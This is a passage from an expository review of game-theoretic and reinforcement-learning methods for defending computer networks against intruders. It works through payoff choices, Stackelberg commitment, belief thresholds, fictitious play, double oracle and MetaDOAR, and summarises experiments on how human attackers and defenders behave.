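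Bates and colleagues tested how much the choice of payoffs matters by training defenders with five payoff schemes on simulated networks of 2 to 50 machines. Defenders trained with a simple scheme, which gave +1 when no machine was compromised and −1 when all were, averaged 2.0 compromised machines. Those trained with an elaborate scheme, which had penalties for each machine and action, averaged 6.2. A scheme that gave only −1 for total compromise did worst, at 10.3, because defenders rarely experience total compromise as they improve and so get little feedback to learn from.

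In CAGE 2, defenders trained on a simple payoff scheme kept intruders away from most high-privilege accounts, but the attacker disrupted the main operational server 0.28 times per run, compared with 0.03 under the standard payoffs. Which defender is better still depends on how harmful that server's downtime is.

The nearest available figure for the cost of stolen data is often an industry average. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, based on a study of 602 organisations. IBM sells security products, and costs vary widely by country. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives $11.5 million for the United States. About 63% of the global figure comes from detection, escalation and lost business, so a modeller who uses the full figure in a game that already charges for investigations and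 downtime counts some costs twice.

Averages also don't show how the losses are spread. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* draws each incident's cost from a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long right tail, and corrects it over time with the organisation's own records. If the median loss were $1 million and one incident in twenty cost more than $20 million, the mean would be about $5.25 million. The game needs the mean because the players maximise expected totals, but even this curve underestimates how often the largest losses occur. Expected totals also treat a 1% chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million. A company that would be bankrupted by the $100 million loss should weigh it more than 100 times as heavily as the $1 million loss.

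Some losses from a data breach don't appear in the company's accounts. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) counts victims' losses from identity theft in money, time and health care, and finds that identity thefts rise one to two months after very large breaches. A hospital that valued patient records only by its own fines and legal fees would protect them less than its patients would want.

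The attacker's payoffs are guesses. Besides the cost and risk of an attack, they may include the target's propaganda value, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014). Modelers often use the public severity score of each software flaw instead. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) combines such scores with the probability of exploitation to value every machine for both sides, on scales of 1 to 10. Severity scores take no account of what a machine holds, so they rate the same flaw equally on a test server and on the payroll server, though few thieves would value the two servers equally.

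### When one side's loss is the other's gain

A zero-sum game avoids this guesswork because the attacker's payoffs are the negative of the defender's. Every equilibrium has the same value, so the defender doesn't need to know which one the attacker is playing. Hammar also points out that some attackers do want maximum damage, as in the NotPetya attack of 2017. As in the route game, the defender's strategy limits the expected loss whatever the attacker wants, as long as the model's actions and probabilities are right.

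The zero-sum assumption is often wrong because it counts every loss to the defender as a gain for the attacker. A zero-sum attacker gains when the defender closes a gateway and locks out customers, so simulated attackers may set off alarms just to provoke a shutdown. A saboteur might behave this way, but a spy wants the network to keep running. A defender who prepares for provocation may wait too long to act against a spy.

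Lanier and Vorobeychik use a general-sum game in CyGym, meaning that the two sides' aims need not be directly opposed. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026), which covers networks of up to 20,000 devices, they assume a zero-sum game.

### Moving together or committing first

So far both sides have chosen without seeing the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds after observing it. This suits defences that stay in place long enough for an intruder to study them, such as patrol schedules, firewall rules and decoy placement.

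Suppose the defender in the route game announces how often each route will be watched. The attacker then picks the route with the larger expected loss, so the defender's best announcement is again the mixture that makes the two losses equal, with the web server watched 70.8% of the time. The expected loss is 3.75, the same as when both players choose at the same time. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the two cases give the same result in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The equilibrium mixture already limits the loss from the attacker's best reply, so announcing it does not increase the loss.

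However, randomising helps only if the attacker sees no more than the probabilities. If the attacker learns each morning which route the defender is watching, the defender can do no better than always watch the web server and lose 4.8. For that reason, *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) treats the two cases as separate games. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) adds an attacker who has only a belief about the defences and one who knows nothing about them.

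When the intruder and the defender have different aims, the defender can lose less by committing to a strategy first. Suppose the intruder wants an employee's e-mail, so a successful attack through the workstation is worth 10 to the intruder and one through the web server is worth 6, while the company still loses 6 and 10. If both sides choose at the same time, at equilibrium the defender watches the web server 29.2% of the time, the intruder attacks it 37.5% of the time, and the company loses 3.75 on average. If the defender first commits to watching the web server 30% of the time, the intruder gains an average of 3.80 by attacking the workstation and 3.72 by attacking the web server. The intruder therefore always attacks the workstation, and the company's average loss falls to 2.28.

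That saving depends on a difference of 0.08 in a guessed payoff. If the intruder couldn't tell the routes apart and chose by coin toss, the company would lose 4.24. If the intruder valued the routes as the company does, they would attack the web server and the company would lose 6.2. The zero-sum mixture would keep the loss to 3.75 in all of these cases.

Rahman and colleagues found a similar weakness when they placed decoys in two simulated games. The defender's best commitment left the attacker indifferent between five targets in one game and nine in the other. The standard solution assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender prefers. If the attacker instead spreads attacks evenly over the tied targets, the defender scores about half a point less than predicted in the first game and 17 points less in the second. Ties are common in networks because many machines are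 copies of one another. A strategy designed for an attacker who makes some mistakes improved the defender's results by 46% to 175%, even when the defender had misjudged how error-prone the attacker was.

Defenders often don't know whether an attacker has studied their defenses. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this uncertainty is harmless in a large class of security games, because the best strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move together. In the e-mail example, the defender's mixture is about 29% either way. But the result can fail when an attacker strikes several targets at once, as network intruders often do. A defender who commits first needs to know the attacker's payoffs, while the attacker only has to observe the defender's strategy. If both sides move together, the attacker must also know the defender's payoffs, which is less plausible.

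### Judging someone else's model

Most of the trouble in a published game model comes to light with a few questions:

- How many minutes does one step represent, and how far ahead does the discount factor let the players look?
- Which ways into the network are missing from the attacker's list?
- Could the network's existing monitoring tools produce the defender's observations?
- Which probabilities did the modeller measure, and which did the modeller choose for convenience?
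- How much downtime do the payoffs treat as equal to one stolen database, and would the company's managers accept that rate?
- What does the attacker want and see, and how much does the defender lose if either assumption is wrong?
- Do the results hold up when the order of moves is random and a tied attacker picks the target that hurts most?
- Did the modeller repeat the training several times and report which machines fell, or only the average payoff?

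## Computing strategies for both sides

Solving such a game means finding an equilibrium, and the methods for doing so all fix one side's strategy and find the other side's best response to it. A fixed attacker is part of the environment, so the defender faces an ordinary planning problem under uncertainty. Even that problem can be very large when the state is hidden, and Hammar notes that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for partially observable stochastic games. Practical methods therefore rely on special features of a game or accept approximate answers.

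### Thresholds on belief

Suppose a defender has a single decision to make, whether to isolate a server or leave it running. Isolating a clean server costs 5 in lost work, and leaving an intruder alone costs 10. If the defender believes with probability *b* that an intruder is inside, isolating costs 5(1 − *b*) on average and leaving the server alone costs 10*b*. Isolating is cheaper when

5(1 − *b*) < 10*b*, or *b* > 1/3.

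The threshold is the cost of a needless isolation divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed intrusion. In the earlier example, two bursts of alerts raised the defender's belief in an intrusion from 2% to about 20% and then to 75%. The defender waits after the first burst, when waiting costs 2.0 on average and isolating costs 4.0, and isolates after the second, when waiting would cost 7.5 and isolating 1.3. If a missed intrusion cost 100 instead of 10, the threshold would be 4.8% and the defender would isolate after the first burst.

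The one-step rule treats the decision as final, but a defender who waits can usually look again. Suppose waiting one more step costs 1 if an intruder is inside and gives the defender one more reading before the final choice. As before, a burst appears in 60% of steps with an intrusion and 5% of steps without one. For any starting belief between 4% and 54%, the defender will then isolate the server after a burst and leave it alone after a quiet step. The average cost of waiting has three parts: *b* for the extra step, 5 × 0.05(1 − *b*) for isolating a clean server after a false burst, and 10 × 0.4*b* for missing an intruder who stayed quiet. They add up to 0.25 + 4.75*b*, while isolating at once costs 5 − 5*b*. The two are equal at

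*b* = 4.75 / 9.75 ≈ 0.487.

The option of a second look raises the threshold from 33% to 49% because it prevents most needless isolations. If the loss from the extra step were 5.5 or more, the second look would not be worthwhile, and the threshold would return to 33%.

Thresholds also depend on how many defensive actions are left. In the stopping game of *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, the defender takes actions in a fixed order, from least to most disruptive, and chooses only when to take the next one. The version in Hammar's thesis has seven actions, from revoking user certificates to closing the gateway. Hammar proves that, for any fixed attacker strategy, the defender has a best response made up of seven thresholds, one for each number of actions remaining. The threshold never falls as the actions run out, so closing the gateway requires at least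 as much suspicion as revoking certificates.

The proof assumes that the higher the alert total, the stronger the evidence of an intrusion. The invented alert table in the section on measurement meets this condition, since a low reading is 0.57 times as likely during an intrusion as without one, a medium reading 1.4 times and a high reading 5 times. Hammar checked the condition on the curves he had fitted to his emulation, and it held for almost all of the roughly 241 million pairs of alert totals he compared. An intruder who switched off a logging program would break the condition, because an unusually low total would then also suggest an intrusion.

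If the defender uses thresholds, the attacker also has a best response made of thresholds. The attacker starts an intrusion when the defender's belief is low and stops it when the belief is high. To do this, the attacker must be able to work out the defender's belief, which fits Hammar's worst-case assumption that the attacker sees everything.

Thresholds make the search much smaller, because seven numbers replace a rule for every possible belief. To tune them, Hammar's program shifts all seven at once, each randomly up or down by a small amount, and simulates some attacks. It then shifts them all the opposite way, simulates again and moves the thresholds towards whichever set did better. Each adjustment needs only two batches of simulations, however many thresholds there are. The method guarantees only a local optimum, a set of thresholds that no small change improves.

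### A best response to a fixed attacker

Many games have no such convenient structure. Researchers have published more than 35 methods for CAGE-2, the training simulation with 145 defensive actions, nearly all of them without a formal model. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) provides one, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is in effect a game in which one player can't see the whole state and the other follows a script.

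Their model covers 11 hosts in three subnets. For each host, it records the attacker's progress on a seven-level scale, which services are running (including decoys), and which of those services the attacker has scanned. That gives about 10³⁹ states. At each step, the defender loses 10 points if the attacker has disrupted the main operational server, 1 for each compromised host in the two inner subnets, and 0.1 for each compromised client machine. The defender also loses 1 point for restoring a host.

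No computer can store a probability for each of 10³⁹ states, so Le and Stadler use a particle filter, which represents the belief as a collection of simulated networks. After each real observation, the program picks one of the simulated networks at random, applies the defender's last action to it and lets the scripted attacker move. It keeps the result only if the simulated observation matches the real one, and repeats this until the collection is full again. It then draws one simulated network from the collection and feeds its state to a neural network, which chooses the next action. The neural network is trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much the strategy can change in one update.

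Each training run had 400 rounds of 100 simulated attacks, with 100 steps per attack. Le and Stadler compared their trained defender's scores with the published scores of CARDIFF, the top method on the benchmark's leaderboard, against two scripted attackers. B-line knows the network and heads straight for the main operational server, while Meander explores and tries to take over every host it finds. Over 100 steps against Meander, Le and Stadler's defender lost 11.56 points and CARDIFF lost 16.6. The gap was much smaller against B-line, where their defender lost 12.82 points and CARDIFF lost 13.76, and there was no gap over 30 steps.

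Le and Stadler trained a separate defender for each script, so all of these results assume that the defender already knows which attacker it faces. Without a game, this training gives no upper bound on the defender's loss against any other attacker. In the route game, a defender who always watches the web server has the same problem when the attacker tries the workstation.

The particle filter also depends on the script. If a real attacker caused an observation that was impossible under the script, no simulated network would match it, and the loop, as Le and Stadler write it, would never finish.

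The model is still useful because it provides a way to compute a best response in a very large problem. Le and Stadler suggest reversing it to find the best attacker against a fixed defender, and eventually solving the game in which both sides adapt. Fictitious play and double oracle, the two main ways to solve that game, both use a best-response program but differ in the opponent strategy it responds to.

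### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. In every round, each side finds its best response to the average of the other side's past moves, then adds that response to its own record. The method's output is each side's average play over all rounds, rather than its latest move.

In the route game, suppose the defender starts by watching the web server and the attacker by attacking it. In round 2 the attacker switches to the workstation, where an attack is worth 4.8, compared with 2.0 at the watched web server. The defender switches to the workstation in round 4, because only one of the first three attacks came through the web server, less than the 37.5% that would justify watching it. The attacker returns to the web server in round 6, after the defender has left it unwatched for two rounds. Both sides keep switching in this way, and their averages swing above and below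 the equilibrium by shrinking amounts.

After 100 rounds (with ties settled in favour of the workstation), the defender has watched the web server 72% of the time and the attacker has attacked it 46% of the time. The equilibrium figures are 70.8% and 37.5%. With the frequencies from the 100 rounds, the defender loses at most 3.79 on average against any attacker, and the attacker gains at least 3.51 on average against any defender. The difference, 0.28, is the exploitability of the pair of strategies, which measures how far they are from equilibrium, where it is zero.

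Fictitious play always approaches an equilibrium in zero-sum games with finitely many strategies if every best response is exact. It can be slow, as the attacker's 46% shows. In some games that are not zero-sum, the average strategies cycle forever.

Hammar's algorithm, Threshold Fictitious Play (T-FP), applies this to the stopping game. In each round, it tunes a new set of thresholds for each side against the other side's average strategy, which picks at random from all the sets that side has learned so far. If the defender acts during an intrusion, it gains 20 divided by the number of actions it has left. If it acts when there is no intrusion, it loses 2 divided by the same number. It also loses 1 for each step of an intrusion that it ignores. Each defensive action raises the chance per step that the intrusion ends, from about 7% with all seven actions left to 50% with one left.

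Hammar ran 500 rounds of T-FP on the simulator and repeated the run four times with different random seeds. One run took about five hours on a single graphics processor, and testing the strategies in the emulation took another 12. The 500 rounds were enough to bring the measured exploitability down to his target, and the strategies did almost as well in the emulation as in the simulator.

He compared the learned defender with three fixed rules. The first takes a defensive action whenever there is an alert. The second follows Snort, a widely used open-source intrusion detection system, and acts once Snort has dropped 100 packets. The third is an unrealistic ideal that knows when the intrusion starts and takes all seven actions in the next seven steps. As the simulated attacker learned, the alert and Snort rules did worse and worse, while the T-FP defender improved. In the emulation, the T-FP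 defender blocked more attack traffic than either rule. It blocked slightly more client traffic than the Snort rule and less than the alert rule.

Hammar also compared T-FP with two other algorithms. Neural fictitious self-play, which trains neural networks and does not use thresholds, approached equilibrium much more slowly. HSVI, a dynamic programming method guaranteed to converge in games where only one side lacks information, brought its error below 5 within an hour. Hammar had expected HSVI to take much longer and concluded that it and T-FP converge about equally well. Using thresholds therefore gives T-FP a clear advantage over a general learning method, but not over a good exact method on a game this small.

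In the solved game, the defender's expected total is lowest when it believes the chance of an intrusion is about 25%, so this is the belief an attacker wants it to hold. At lower beliefs, the defender is less likely to waste actions on a network with no intruder. At higher ones, it may use up all its actions before the attacker can do any damage, and if it is certain of an intrusion, the attacker's best choice is to leave.

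The experiment has two limitations. The attacker adapts only its timing, because the program draws the attack steps at random from a list during an intrusion. Hammar also measures exploitability with best responses found by the same kind of approximate search that trained the strategies. If that search overlooks a better attack, the measured exploitability is too low, so a value near zero is encouraging but doesn't prove that the strategies are in equilibrium.

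### Dividing a large network into small games

The stopping game has only three states because it treats the whole network as a single unit. A defender who also has to decide *which* server to act on must track the state of each one. In Hammar's larger game, the defender can move a server to another zone of the network, redirect or block its traffic, shut it down or revoke access to it. With ten zones, each server has 40 possible states, determined by its zone, whether the attacker has discovered it and whether the attacker has compromised it. For 64 servers, that makes about 3 × 10¹⁰² combinations.

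Hammar breaks the game up in three steps. The first splits the network into workflows, groups of servers that together provide one service, such as a web shop. Each server must belong to exactly one workflow, so a shared server has to be divided into several virtual ones. The second step splits each workflow into its individual servers. The third separates the choice of which action to take on a server from the choice of when to take it. As before, the timing follows a threshold rule. The attacker may have not yet found the server, found it or compromised it, so the defender's belief is a point in a triangle, which a curve divides into a region for waiting and a region for acting.

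The computer can solve 64 games with 40 states each, at the same time on different processors, instead of one game with 3 × 10¹⁰² states. Hammar proves that the best responses in the small games combine into a best response in the full game. His algorithm, Decompositional Fictitious Play, runs fictitious play on the small games. In tests on a twin with 64 servers, it learned strategies close to an equilibrium and clearly outperformed a leading existing algorithm.

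The proof is exact but depends on the servers not affecting one another. In the model, an attacker's chance of taking over a server depends only on that server's state and the actions aimed at it. Taking over the web server therefore makes it no easier to break into the database behind it, although most serious intrusions spread from machine to machine in this way.

The value of the service must also be a sum of separate contributions from each server. Suppose a login page calls an application server, which calls a database. Hammar's formula counts the working servers at or below each point in the chain, which gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 when everything works. This counts the login page once, the application server twice and the database three times, so shutting down the login page lowers the value by only 1, even though clients could then not use the service at all. A defender trained on this model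 would be too willing to shut down the machines at the front of a service.

### Double oracle

Fictitious play keeps a record of every past response and weights them all equally. Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, uses past responses more efficiently. It keeps a short list of strategies for each side and solves the small game between the lists exactly. Then a best-response program for each side, called an oracle, searches for a better strategy that is not on that side's list. If either oracle finds one, the algorithm adds it to the list and solves the game again.

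In the route game, it starts with one strategy on each side:

| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Loss at equilibrium | Attacker's best response | Defender's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch web server | Attack web server | 2.0 | Attack workstation, for 4.8 (new) | Watch web server, for 2.0 |
| 2 | Watch web server | Attack web server, attack workstation | 4.8 | Attack workstation, for 4.8 | Watch workstation, for 1.2 (new) |
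| 3 | Watch web server, watch workstation | Attack web server, attack workstation | 3.75 | Nothing better | Nothing better |

The best responses also give upper and lower limits on the game's value. After round 1, the attacker's best response makes a defender who always watches the web server lose 4.8, and the defender's best response holds an attacker who always uses the web server to 2.0. The game's value must lie between these limits, and by round 3 both are 3.75.

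On a game this small, the method lists every strategy and saves no work. It saves work when most strategies are useless. Suppose the company also has a printer, and a successful attack on it causes a loss of 1. The attacker can never gain more than 0.8 from the printer, so neither "attack printer" nor "watch printer" is ever a best response, and the method stops at 3.75 without considering any mixture that includes either. The lists often stay short in games with millions of strategies.

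Double oracle always ends at an equilibrium if the number of strategies is finite and the best responses are exact. But nobody can compute an exact best response in a game with many steps. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) adapts double oracle to such games by training each new strategy with reinforcement learning and estimating the payoffs between the listed strategies by playing them against each other in the simulator.

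If every trained response is within some margin ε of the best possible one, the result is an ε-equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than ε by changing strategy. But ε is unknown, and when training finds no better response, the method can't tell whether none exists or the search missed it. If the defender's training in round 2 of the route game had failed to discover "watch workstation", the method would have stopped there and reported a loss of 4.8 as the equilibrium.

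### Searching among many devices

Training a best response is especially hard when each move can involve any group of machines, because the number of possible groups doubles with every machine added. Reinforcement learning often uses two neural networks, an actor that proposes actions and a critic that estimates how good they are. Lanier and Vorobeychik found that the actor tends to get stuck on poor proposals when there are this many combinations.

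DOAR, a method for the CyGym simulator, goes through the devices one at a time and uses a critic to score every action that could be taken on that device alone, including doing nothing. For each device, it picks randomly from the five best actions, favoring those with higher scores. It then combines the choices for all devices into one joint move. The number of actions to score therefore grows in proportion to the number of devices.

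This gives a better response than the current strategy but not necessarily the best one, as Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge. It can miss actions that only work together. For example, if two infected servers keep reinfecting each other, cleaning either one alone achieves nothing, so the critic gives both actions a low score and DOAR may never try cleaning both at once.

The strategies act on recent observations instead of a full belief, which weakens the guarantee further. The defender in the threshold example waits after one burst of alerts and acts after two. A strategy that uses only the latest reading can't do this, because the two bursts look identical. At most, training finds the best response among strategies with the same limited memory.

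Lanier and Vorobeychik mainly checked the DOAR strategies by replacing one side's strategy with a simple alternative, such as random actions or none, in a 10-device network modelled on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against US infrastructure. Neither side gained by switching. Any equilibrium must pass this test, but passing it is weak evidence of an equilibrium because a clever new attack is a much more serious threat than a random one.

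Scoring every device at every step becomes too slow on large networks, so in February 2026 Lanier and Vorobeychik added a filter to DOAR and called the result MetaDOAR. A small neural network rates each device's relevance based on the current situation, the device's number of connections, whether the player can see it and whether the attacker owns it. DOAR then considers only the few most relevant devices. Their number grows with the logarithm of the network's size, from 3 for 1,000 devices to 5 for 20,000. MetaDOAR also stores the critic's scores and reuses them when nearly the same situation recurs, unless the device or one of its neighbours has changed.

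The filter learns which devices matter by a crude rule. It raises the scores of all the devices it selected when a step goes well, whether or not they contributed, and lowers them all when a step goes badly. Lanier and Vorobeychik call this a heuristic and do not claim that it converges.

They do prove a limit on the harm from ignoring devices. Let Δ be the largest amount that a player could lose in any state because the filter left out the best action. Against a fixed opponent, the player's expected total then falls short of the best possible by at most

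Δ / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.99, the limit is 100Δ, so a filter that could lose 0.1 at a single step might lose 10 in total. The proof assumes that the critic is perfect, the player can work out the full state from the observations, and every stored score is up to date. Lanier and Vorobeychik don't measure Δ, so the formula shows how errors add up but not whether they are small.

They compared MetaDOAR with plain DOAR and five other learning methods on simulated networks of up to 10,000 devices. The table gives the average payoff per device, where higher is better:

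| Devices | Devices considered per move | DOAR | Best of the other five | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 24.88 | 50.01 | 51.52 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.008 | 2.27 | 2.97 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.140 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

MetaDOAR had the highest payoff at every network size, but each figure comes from only two training runs. With 10 devices, the margin of error was more than 20, so its lead there isn't meaningful. With 1,000 devices, its payoff was about twice the next best, a lead much larger than the error. In a separate test at that size, letting the filter pass 150 devices instead of 3 slightly lowered the payoff, from 138.7 to 135.1, which suggests that the narrow filter wasn't limiting performance.

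The payoff is a poor measure of success because it averages the attacker's and the defender's results, and in a zero-sum game that average is always zero. The theory in the paper assumes a zero-sum game, but the experiments reuse CyGym's payoffs, in which the defender also earns credit for completed work. A high average therefore means that the two sides together did well, but they may still be far from an equilibrium. Lanier and Vorobeychik do not report exploitability. Double oracle is guaranteed to find an equilibrium in zero-sum games, but that guarantee doesn't automatically apply to these experiments.

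The filter also applies to both sides. A simulated attacker who considers only five devices out of 20,000 may never discover that the defender's filter leaves out a particular server, and the loop would then stop with that gap still open to a real attacker, who has no such restriction. Training a final attacker without the filter against the finished defender could reveal such gaps, at least on a network small enough to allow it.

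On a network of 20,000 devices, Lanier and Vorobeychik measured only time per decision and memory use, so their tests show that MetaDOAR can run at that size but not how well it would defend the network. MetaDOAR was typically about as fast as DOAR or faster, while the general multi-agent learning methods ran out of memory.

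## Forecasting what an attacker will do

Solving a game produces a strategy for the attacker as well as the defender, but the attacker's strategy may be a poor forecast of what a real intruder will do. An equilibrium describes a well-informed attacker who calculates perfectly and assumes that the defender does too. A particular intruder may know little about the network, prefer familiar tools or be careless. In the route game, the equilibrium attacker goes through the web server 37.5% of the time, but real attacks may not follow that proportion.

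### What an equilibrium predicts

The 37.5% figure is a weak prediction even if the attacker calculates perfectly. At equilibrium, both routes are worth the same to the attacker, so always using the workstation works as well as mixing the two, and a long run of workstation attacks would not be evidence of a mistake. An equilibrium more reliably predicts what a capable attacker will avoid, such as the low-value printer in the double oracle example.

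In a zero-sum game with correct numbers, the equilibrium strategy limits the defender's average loss whatever the attacker does, so the method is usually defended on the grounds that no forecast is needed. In the route game that limit is 3.75, but a single attack can do more damage. When the defender follows the equilibrium strategy, 37.5% of attacks on the web server still succeed, and each causes a loss of 10.

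The limit also covers only the attacker's choices and assumes a fixed level of skill. The figure of 3.75 assumes that close watching catches 80% of attacks. If a more skilled intruder got past it 40% of the time instead of 20%, a defender keeping the same watch would lose 5.17 on average to attacks on the web server. A defender who relies on the worst case is therefore still forecasting how skilled the attacker is.

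A defender who plays safe also gives up what it could gain from an attacker's mistakes. Recovering some of that gain requires a model of how real attackers depart from perfect play.

### Attackers who choose imperfectly

Quantal response, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, assumes that players usually pick better actions but sometimes pick worse ones, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of choosing action *a* is

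*e*^(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ *e*^(λ*U*(*b*)),

where *U*(*a*) is the expected payoff of *a*, the sum runs over all available actions *b*, and λ is the attacker's precision. At a precision of 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the choices approach a best response.

Suppose the defender always watches the web server, so that attacking it gains 2.0 on average and attacking the workstation gains 4.8. A perfect attacker never picks the web server. An attacker with a precision of 0.5 picks it with probability *e*^1.0 / (*e*^1.0 + *e*^2.4) = 2.72 / 13.74, or about 20%. The defender can then look for the watch rate that loses least to such an attacker:

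| Attacker's precision | Chance of attacking an always-watched web server | Best watch rate for the web server | Average loss at that rate | Average loss at that rate to a perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 50% | 100% | 3.40 | 4.80 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 97.2% | 3.59 | 4.70 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 76.1% | 3.72 | 3.94 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 72.1% | 3.74 | 3.80 |
| Perfect | 0% | 70.8% | 3.75 | 3.75 |

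Raising the watch rate from 70.8% to about 76% gains the defender 0.03 if the attacker's precision is 0.5, but loses 0.19 if the attacker is perfect. The defender should therefore raise it only if at least 86% sure that the attacker is the imprecise kind. The route game shows little of the model's benefit because its two routes are worth nearly the same to the attacker at any sensible watch rate. Rahman and colleagues' much larger gains came from games in which many targets tied.

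The defender has to estimate the precision from past choices. If 20 out of 100 attacks went for a web server that was always under watch, the estimate is ln(80/20) / 2.8 ≈ 0.5, where 2.8 is the difference between the two payoffs. With only ten attacks, two of them on the web server, one more or one fewer there would move the estimate to 0.30 or 0.78. The estimate also depends on the unit of loss, so if every loss in the table doubled, a precision of 0.25 would describe the same attacker. Anything the payoffs leave out affects the estimate too. An intruder who has a good web exploit and nothing else will look imprecise, even though attacking the web server is a sensible choice.

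Cognitive hierarchy models explain mistakes as the result of shallow reasoning. In the model that Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players choose the best response assuming their opponents are level 0, and players at each higher level do the same assuming a mixture of all the levels below them. The share of players at level *k* is *e*^(−τ)τ^*k* / *k*!, where τ is the average level. Camerer and colleagues found that a τ of about 1.5 fitted many laboratory games.

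With that average, 22% of attackers in the route game choose at random. A third are at level 1 and expect the defender to choose at random, which makes the web server worth 5.0 and the workstation 3.0, so they attack the web server. Level-2 attackers expect mostly level-1 defenders, who watch the web server because they expect random attacks. They therefore choose the workstation, as do attackers at all higher levels. The model forecasts that 45% of attacks will come through the web server. The defender's best reply to this forecast is to watch the web server constantly, for an average loss of 3.55, but the loss would again be 4.8 against any attacker who noticed.

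Neither model describes learning. Instance-based learning, which Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues introduced in 2003, assumes that people choose by recalling what happened in similar situations, and that they recall recent and frequent experiences more easily. Suppose an attacker has tried the web server four times. The latest attempt, one day ago, gained 10, and the attempts 4, 9 and 16 days ago gained nothing. In a simple version of the model, each experience is weighted by 1 divided by the square root of its age in days, so the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. The remembered value of the web server is 10 × 1 / 2.08 = 4.8, almost twice the plain average of 2.5. A defender could use this to forecast that an intruder will return to a machine soon after a success there, even if the odds no longer justify it.

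### Experiments with people

In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how skilled people depart from perfect play. They recruited 61 people who had passed a hacking test and gave each two days to break into an imitation small-business network of 38 virtual machines and steal data. Thirteen machines formed the only workable route to the deepest targets. In two of the three rounds, with 19 and 22 people, the researchers planted cues along this route that they expected to trigger known biases. These included accounts that looked like administrators' but had no special rights, and a note offering a quick, risky password alongside a slower, more reliable way in. The other round, with 20 people, had no cues.

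Most participants never got past the second of 12 stages, so a model that assumed a perfect attacker taking the shortest path would have greatly overestimated their progress. The cues appeared to slow them further. In the second round with cues, 49.5% of commands went to machines on the route, compared with 67.8% in the round without them, and participants set off more alerts on one of the early machines. People who met no cues got deeper into the network, though the evidence is borderline (*p* = 0.0495). The rounds took place months apart, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

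The experiment is less informative about which bias an attacker has. When Beltz and colleagues analysed the fake administrator accounts separately, they found no significant change in how often people tried to use them. Their software for inferring biases from behaviour is also hard to prove wrong, because an attacker who switches methods after a failure scores higher for base-rate neglect (giving too much weight to the latest result), while one who persists with a failing method scores higher for confirmation bias. Beltz and colleagues plan to scale the five bias scores so that they add up to 1, which leaves no room for an unbiased attacker. They also treat loss aversion in two opposite ways. In the software, it means a preference for actions with little risk of detection, but the password note relies on it to push people towards the riskier shortcut. A forecast would need to use one of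 these meanings, chosen before the attacker acts.

In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) tested whether showing people a forecast of the attacker helps them defend. Eighty workers from an online labour market, all in software or IT services, each played 40 rounds against a program that learned to attack by reinforcement learning. In each round the player protected one of six cloud machines and the program attacked one. Half the players saw only the payoffs and past results. The other half also saw probabilities on the links between machines. Aref and colleagues computed these probabilities from the program's current strategy, using a cognitive hierarchy model that put the program at level 0 and the defender at level 1.

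The players with the forecast protected 85.9% of the data by value, and those without it 85.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.33). The measure leaves little room for a difference, because at most one machine in six can fall in a round. The attacking program also chose at random about two-thirds of the time in the first ten rounds, which left little to forecast. Workers picked which version to play, so the groups were not randomly assigned, and with 40 people in each, the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects. It therefore gives no reason to think that forecasts are useless, but it suggests that putting probabilities on an analyst's screen may achieve little by itself.

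Aref and colleagues found a clearer pattern in how the players reacted to results. After a successful defence, players with the forecast protected the same machine again 36% of the time, compared with 27% for those without it. After a failure, the rates fell to 13% with the forecast and 8% without, both below the 17% expected from a random choice. Aref and colleagues note that a habit of repeating what worked and dropping what failed would explain this as well as any theory of loss aversion. An attacker who noticed the habit would do best to target the machine that had just been breached. A twin that models only the attacker's biases would miss this, so it also needs a realistic model of its own analysts.

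### Attacker twins

Few defenders can experiment on their attackers, so some build a model of one from published reports. *AI-enabled Cybersecurity using Synthetic Data* (Baiardi, Ruggieri and Sammartino) pairs a digital twin of the network with a digital twin of the attacker. The attacker twin has a goal, some initial access rights and information, a memory of recent successes and failures, and a strategy for choosing the next action. Threat intelligence reports supply the goal and the typical techniques. Each action has preconditions, the rights it grants on success, a success probability, a duration and a noise level, which is the chance that a detector notices it.

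In the prototype by Baiardi and colleagues, the attacker can choose actions at random, seek the most access rights, pick the action most likely to succeed, or pick the quietest one. The program runs many independent simulations and counts how often each event occurs. They prefer this to historical data because a new flaw, a new application or a change in the attacker's habits makes past frequencies obsolete, and real attacks can't be repeated to improve the estimate.

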